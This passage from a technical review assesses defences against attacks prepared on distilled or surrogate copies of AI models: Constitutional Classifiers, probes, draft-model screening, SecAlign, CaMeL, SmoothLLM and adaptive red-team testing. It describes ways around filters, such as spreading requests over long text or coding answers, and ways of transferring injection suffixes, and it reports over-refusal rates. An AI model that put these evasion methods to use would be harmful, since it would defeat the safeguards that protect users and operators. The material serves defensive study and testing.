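| Misleading translations (Wallace and colleagues) | Transfer falls from 38 to between 27 and 32.5 per cent | Attack transfer |
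| Poisoned reasoning (Savani and colleagues) | Traces become much less useful for training | Quality of the copy |
| No visible reasoning (Jiang) | Copy's mathematics score falls from 67.8 to 31.4 per cent | Quality of the copy |
| Protected reasoning (OpenAI) | Recovery falls from 54.0 to 0.2 per cent | Access to training data |
| Account and traffic controls at Anthropic (IBTimes UK) | Distillers harvest 90 to 99 per cent less data | Access to training data |
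| Nonsense detector (Krishna and colleagues) | 87 to 99.9 per cent accuracy | Detection of copying |
| Wrong-answer watermark (Krishna and colleagues) | Copy reproduces 53 to 87 per cent of the marked errors | Identification of a copy |

Only one result here measures attack transfer, and it comes from a 2020 translation system. Giving attackers less training data may well reduce transfer too, but the size of the reduction depends on how much data they need.

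### Whether an attacker needs less data than a competitor

A competitor wants a copy that can do most of what the target does. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that a copy's capabilities depend partly on how many of the target's outputs the copier obtains. An attacker needs a copy that shares some of the target's weaknesses, and can start from a public model that already writes fluently and follows instructions. The copy might therefore help an attacker well before it is good enough to compete with the target. If so, a limit on outputs that an operator set to protect the target's capabilities would be too loose to prevent attacks prepared on the copy.

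The handwritten-digit experiments support this. A substitute that classified 67 per cent of digits correctly would have been useless as a product, yet most of the attacks made with it worked on the target. Attacks made with Mu and colleagues' copy trained on 1,000 answers broke GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly as often as those made with the copy trained on 20,000, though the two sets of attacks used different searches. Angell and colleagues found that similarity levelled off early, which also supports this, but transfer did not follow the same curve.

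The results for text classifiers give the idea less support. Krishna and colleagues' copy of a film-review classifier was 89.6 per cent accurate after only 6,735 Wikipedia queries, compared with 93.1 per cent for the target, so it would already have been useful to a competitor. With the smaller query budget, the copied blog classifier described earlier reached 95 per cent of the accuracy it had with five times as many queries, but only 85 per cent of the transfer rate, so the extra queries improved transfer proportionally more than accuracy.

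The order may be reversed for prompt injection, because a hastily distilled copy may obey crude injections that a strong target would ignore. Copying that resistance might take more data than copying ordinary competence, especially if few of the collected answers involve untrusted text. Mu and colleagues' much weaker results on GPT-4o mini suggest that jailbreaking a stronger model may also require more than a cheap copy.

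The inference is therefore plausible for weak targets and narrow tasks but uncertain for current chat models and agents. To set a limit, an operator only needs to test it on its own model. It can distil that model with, say, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 answers, then measure each student's ability and how often attacks found on the student work on the original. A matching set of students trained on another model's answers would serve as a control. If transfer levels off at 10,000 answers while ability is still rising at 100,000, an alarm set at 100,000 related queries would go off too late.

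## Tests of defences that stop transferred attacks

An operator who detects copying too late has to assume that somebody already has a good copy. The operator can then rely only on remaining differences between the copy and the live system, or on limits to what a successful attack can do.

### Training against attacks from public surrogates

*PubDef* describes a defence for image classifiers as a game. The attacker picks a public model and an attack algorithm, uses them to alter a picture, and sends it to the target classifier. The defender can download the same public models and decides how to train the target. The defender's payoff is the target's accuracy on the altered pictures, and the attacker's is the negative of that.

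In a small version of the game, the researchers used four public models and one algorithm. They trained four targets, each against attacks from one of the public models. If the defender can only switch at random between these targets, and both players choose their odds optimally, accuracy is 73.0 per cent. A single target trained on a random mixture of the four attacks was between 90.4 and 96.3 per cent accurate, depending on the attack.

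Training against every public model would take a lot of computation, so the researchers looked for a small set that represented the rest. They found that how a model had been trained mattered most. For CIFAR-10 they used one ordinary model, one trained to cope with corrupted images, and two trained to resist different kinds of adversarial change. Leaving out the corruption-trained model lowered accuracy under attack by 31.7 percentage points. Using all 24 public models instead of four gained only about one point.

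The table compares PubDef with adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks computed from its own gradients. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small pictures, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs. The second number in each cell is the accuracy under the most damaging of 264 attacks, which pair each of 24 public models with each of 11 algorithms.

| Training | CIFAR-10, normal / attacked (%) | CIFAR-100, normal / attacked (%) | ImageNet, normal / attacked (%) |
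|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3 / 0.0 | 81.5 / 0.0 | 80.4 / 0.0 |
| Best adversarial training | 85.3 / 68.8 | 68.8 / 32.8 | 63.0 / 36.2 |
| PubDef | 96.1 / 88.6 | 76.2 / 50.8 | 78.6 / 63.0 |

PubDef had trained on only three or four of these attacks. Its worst result on the others was at most 7.6 points below its worst result on the training attacks, which suggests that attacks from different public models have a lot in common.

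However, the game excludes shadow models, because its rules don't allow the attacker to train a model. The researchers acknowledge that a determined attacker could get around the defence by labelling training data with the target's answers. An attacker with the target's weights reduced PubDef's accuracy to zero. Attacks prepared on a distilled copy should be more effective than those prepared on a public surrogate and less effective than those using the exact weights, but the tests don't show by how much. PubDef may even make copying more attractive, since it makes attacks prepared on free public models less effective.

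The method does not seem to have a published equivalent for language models. It depends on a fixed limit on how much an image can be changed, whereas a jailbreak can be any text. Developers do train language models and filters on known attacks, but this is less systematic than choosing a few surrogate models to represent all the others.

### Filters that the copy lacks

Copying a model doesn't automatically copy the filters around it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested such filters at Anthropic. One classifier checks the user's input, and another checks the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it at any token. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used a language model to generate training examples of both. They then translated and reworded the examples and disguised some with known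 jailbreaks.

A suffix tuned on a copy may overcome the main model's refusal, but the answer will still contain forbidden information in plain words, which the output filter can detect. To evade the filter, the attacker needs an input that also makes the model disguise its answer, which tends to make the answer worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied two attacks with disguised answers to Claude Opus 4 while it took a test of hard multiple-choice science questions, on which guessing would score about 25 per cent. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent under one attack and 49 per cent under the other.

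Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a guarded prototype, meaning a single method that would get detailed answers to ten dangerous questions. About 183 active participants, who knew how the system was built, attacked it live for an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. Nobody submitted a method that answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a commercial product.

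A later version blocked over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts of types missing from its training data, compared with 14 per cent for the same model without filters. It refused an extra 0.38 per cent of real conversations and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. The bounty hunters did not attack this version, so its block rate comes from a fixed set of attempts.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the bounty hunters' prompts with parts of the system removed. About 16 per cent succeeded on a model with no safety training and 14 per cent on a model with it. Adding the input filter lowered the success rate to 2 per cent, and adding both filters lowered it to 0.5 per cent. Safety training, the part of the defence that a stolen copy includes, contributed very little. The comparison isn't entirely fair to safety training, because the bounty hunters had often reworded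 their questions to look harmless. This rewording is also why so few prompts succeeded on the model with no safety training.

### Cheaper filters and a probe inside the model

Cunningham and colleagues found ways around the original filters. Some attackers spread a request over a long, harmless-looking text, and others had the model answer in a code that made sense only to someone who had read the question. The researchers therefore built a filter that reads the question and answer together, and then two versions that need less computation.

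The version that needs the least compute starts with a probe, a linear classifier that reads the main model's activations as that model writes. The probe sends about 5.5 per cent of conversations to a separate language model, and the system combines the scores from the probe and the separate model. In the table, a vulnerability is serious if attackers could use it to get answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

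| Filter | Relative cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073 |
| One filter for question and answer | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then a filter | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050 |

The new design saves a great deal of computation, but the gain in security is less certain. At the old filters' rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the new refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the earlier 0.38 per cent. However, their own rebuild of the earlier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073 per cent, so most of that drop has little to do with the probe.

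No bounty hunter found a universal jailbreak for either of the two cheaper versions. Experts outside the programme did find some for the version without a probe, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

The probe may be especially hard to evade for an attacker with a distilled copy, because the copy's activations differ from the target's and the attacker cannot use them to check whether an input will set off the probe. An attacker who stole the exact weights could compute the target's activations and train a similar probe to practise against. These are inferences, because the published tests used attacks on the live system rather than attacks prepared on a copy.

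An attacker can also imitate a filter from its visible decisions, as *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) demonstrates on three commercial chat services. The attacker may therefore be able to add a surrogate filter to the surrogate model.

### Trying the prompt on a small model first

An operator can also use transfer for defence. If a prompt that breaks a large model tends to get unsafe answers from a small one, the operator can run every prompt on the small model first. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*. A small "draft" model writes 20 answers to the prompt, and the classifier Llama Guard 2 checks each one. If it flags four or more, the system refuses the prompt. Otherwise the large model answers, and its answer is not checked.

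The draft models had only 125 and 135 million parameters. With the smaller one, the system missed 32.4 per cent fewer attacks on average than Llama Guard did from the prompts alone. The reduction was 57 per cent for suffixes from a gradient search, but only 7.7 per cent for AutoDAN, a method that evolves more readable jailbreaks. Llama Guard caught 71.6 per cent of the AutoDAN attacks on Llama 3 70B when it read only the prompts.

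The researchers also compared the system with a check on the large model's actual answer. The system missed 17.4 per cent fewer attacks on average, but this advantage varied widely across the combinations tested, with a standard deviation of 44.7. The target models all dated from 2024.

The system took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds to reject an attack, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 seconds for a check of the prompt alone. For harmless prompts, it added 0.59 per cent to the response time. Checking the large model's answer took about 102 seconds for AutoDAN attacks on Llama 3 70B, but that check started only after the answer was complete. A filter that checks the answer as the model writes it, like those of Sharma and colleagues, could have stopped the answer sooner.

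The system wrongly refused about 2 per cent of harmless prompts, the same as Llama Guard alone. The true figure may be higher. Letting the system tolerate slightly more flagged answers should have raised its accuracy on harmless prompts above 98 per cent, but Cai and colleagues report in an appendix that it reached 95 per cent. Even 2 per cent is 40 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's latest filter, although the two teams used different prompts.

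It is also doubtful that the system really detects transferred jailbreaks. The smaller draft model, OPT-125M, never had safety training, so it has no refusals for a jailbreak to overcome. Its answers may only make the prompt's subject easier for Llama Guard to recognise. If so, an attacker could get past the system with a request that only a more capable model can understand.

Cai and colleagues discuss an attacker who searches for prompts that work on the target but get harmless answers from the draft model. They argue this would be difficult because the two models split text into different tokens, but they didn't test this. Their argument seems weak because Wang and colleagues searched for prompt injections on several model families at once, and an attacker who rewrites readable prompts doesn't need the tokens to match.

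### Training a model to ignore injected instructions

Filters that block dangerous topics do little against prompt injection, because the injected instruction may be an ordinary request, such as to forward an email. Developers have therefore used methods such as SecAlign to train models to ignore instructions that appear inside documents.

*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) reports how well attacks transferred between two models trained to resist prompt injection. The surrogate was a version of Llama 3 8B with SecAlign training, and the target was Meta-SecAlign-8B, a related model with a related defence. An attack found by a standard gradient search on the surrogate never worked on the target. A stronger search, which used checkpoints saved during the surrogate's defensive training, produced a suffix that succeeded on the target 63.9 per cent of the time without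 access to the target's weights. After a short further search on the target's own weights, the suffix succeeded on 78.3 per cent of new examples.

The success rate was zero with surrogates from the Mistral and Qwen families. So the attacker needed a closely related model with similar training against injections, but not a copy of the target. This suggests that if a distilled copy lacks the target's resistance to injections, the attacker could add it by training the copy with the developer's method, provided the developer has published it.

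### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

The alternative is to assume that some injections will work and to restrict what the model can then do. OWASP lists limiting the effect of unwanted behaviour among its general controls for attacks on deployed models. The chance that an injection causes a harmful action is

P(the model obeys) × P(the system allows the action, given that the model obeys)

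A better copy helps the attacker raise the first of these probabilities, perhaps nearly to one. It has no effect on the second if ordinary software makes the decision by a fixed rule. Suppose an assistant can send email only to addresses the user has typed. An injection telling it to send files to a stranger will fail, even if the wording is completely new, because the software checks the address and doesn't need to recognise the attack. Mistral fixed Le Chat in a similar way after the Imprompter attack, by restricting the images the product could display.

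CaMeL, which researchers from Google and ETH Zurich described in 2025, applies the idea more generally. One model plans the task from the user's request alone. Another, which cannot use tools, extracts information from the untrusted text. Ordinary software records where each piece of information came from and checks it against a policy before carrying out an action.

These restrictions make an assistant less useful. If a user asks it to do whatever their accountant's latest email says, a strict system has to refuse or ask the user to approve each step, because untrusted text would otherwise determine the action. Frequent approval requests are tiresome, and users who stop reading them lose the protection. Somebody also has to write the policies, which is easy for an agent that sends email and much harder for one that browses the whole web.

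The rules also don't stop some attacks. A planted review can still make a summary call a product useless, since the user asked for a summary. If the user tells the assistant to pay an invoice, text in the invoice can still change the amount unless a rule limits it. However, an operator can list which actions remain possible under the rules. Training the model gives no comparable list, and the result for Meta-SecAlign-8B shows that a better search can raise an attack's success rate from zero.

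### Random changes to the input

SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, makes several randomly altered versions of a prompt and combines the model's responses to them. Attack strings found by gradient search often depend on exact characters, so a few random changes may break them. But a persuasive paragraph usually still makes sense with some letters wrong.

Suppose the system makes five versions and goes with the majority. An attack with a 20 per cent chance of surviving in each version wins the vote only about 6 per cent of the time. If that chance is 80 per cent, the attack wins about 94 per cent of the time, so voting makes a sturdy attack slightly more reliable.

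*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that SmoothLLM reduced the success of GCG, the gradient search of Zou and colleagues, much more than that of PAIR, which writes readable prompts. A perplexity filter, which looks for improbable text, did the same. PAIR's prompts from Vicuna also transferred better than GCG's to every model tested except GPT-3.5, so these defences worked less well against the attack that was generally more likely to transfer.

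Random changes may be more useful against a thief who has the exact weights, because they usually undid attacks that worked on only one set of weights in image experiments by Crawford and colleagues. But the thief can also apply random changes while searching for an attack and keep only the inputs that still work.

Randomness can also interfere with a search on the live system. The *PubDef* paper tested an existing defence that adds random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures. The noise raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy under a 1,000-query attack from 0.2 to 66.2 per cent, but lowered its accuracy without an attack from 96.3 to 89.2 per cent. With PubDef training and the same noise, accuracy under the attack was 79.8 per cent. An attacker who can no longer search the live system has more reason to build a copy.

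### The first attempts on the live system

Query limits do little against an attack prepared on a copy of the model, but OWASP notes that a detector that examines each input separately can still catch it. One kind of detector compares the model's responses to the original input and a distorted version, since distortion may stop an adversarial input from working.

Detection helps most when the attacker's copy is poor. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the operator notices each failed attempt with probability *d* and then shuts the attacker out for good. An attacker with an endless supply of independent candidates succeeds before that happens with probability

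*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) *d*)

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Operator notices 10% of failures | Operator notices 50% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 10% |
| 50% | 91% | 67% |

If an attack transfers half the time, the operator often gets no warning. The formula also overstates how well the defence works, because an attacker who loses one account can open another. To end the attack, the operator has to make a change that causes the remaining candidates to fail.

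OWASP recommends deciding in advance how to respond to an alert, for example by suspending the account or disabling the tools that could cause harm. Afterwards, the operator should add the attack to its tests and adjust its detectors. Sharma and colleagues designed their filters to make this easier, since the operator can add a category to the constitution and generate new training examples.

Blocking the exact text is the quickest repair and probably the weakest, because the attacker can use the copy to produce variants. The operator, who has the original weights, can search for variants too and train the filter on all of them. The attacker's copy will also be out of date for a while.

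None of this helps people the attack has already reached. A jailbreak that one user tries may do little damage before the operator reacts, but an injection on a popular web page could reach thousands of assistants within an hour.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Many of these defences perform very well against attacks prepared without knowledge of them. PubDef kept 88.6 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks from public models, but 0 per cent against an attacker who had its weights. Meta-SecAlign-8B resisted a standard attack completely but failed against a better one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports the same pattern for defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, with stronger, adaptive attacks bypassing them. A fixed collection of transferred prompts mostly tests whether a defence stops older attacks.

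A better test gives the attackers the weights of the model and its filters, a full description of the defence, and time to adapt. Few real attackers will have all of this, but no copy can match the model more closely than the model itself. The result should therefore be close to an upper limit on what attackers could achieve with any copy, and it still applies if the weights leak.

Computing attacks on a defended model's real weights is a reliable test only if the search is good. Some defences only make gradients uninformative, a problem known as gradient masking, so a gradient search fails even though successful inputs exist. Testers should therefore also try transferred attacks and gradient-free searches. If an attack from a surrogate model works better than one computed on the real weights, the search on the real weights was probably too weak.

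The test also has to cover the whole product. One apparent universal jailbreak reported in Anthropic's bounty programme came from a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. The scoring needs care too, because Sharma and colleagues found that their most successful participants mainly exploited the automatic grader, for instance with very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected points.

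Testers should use the same settings to measure how many attacks a filter blocks and how many ordinary requests it refuses. Otherwise a filter like the Anthropic prototype, which refused 44 per cent of normal traffic, could look better than one that people can use.

If a system limits what untrusted text can trigger, testers can replace its model with a program that does whatever the attacker wants, then record which actions the surrounding software still allows. This test doesn't require finding a working injection.
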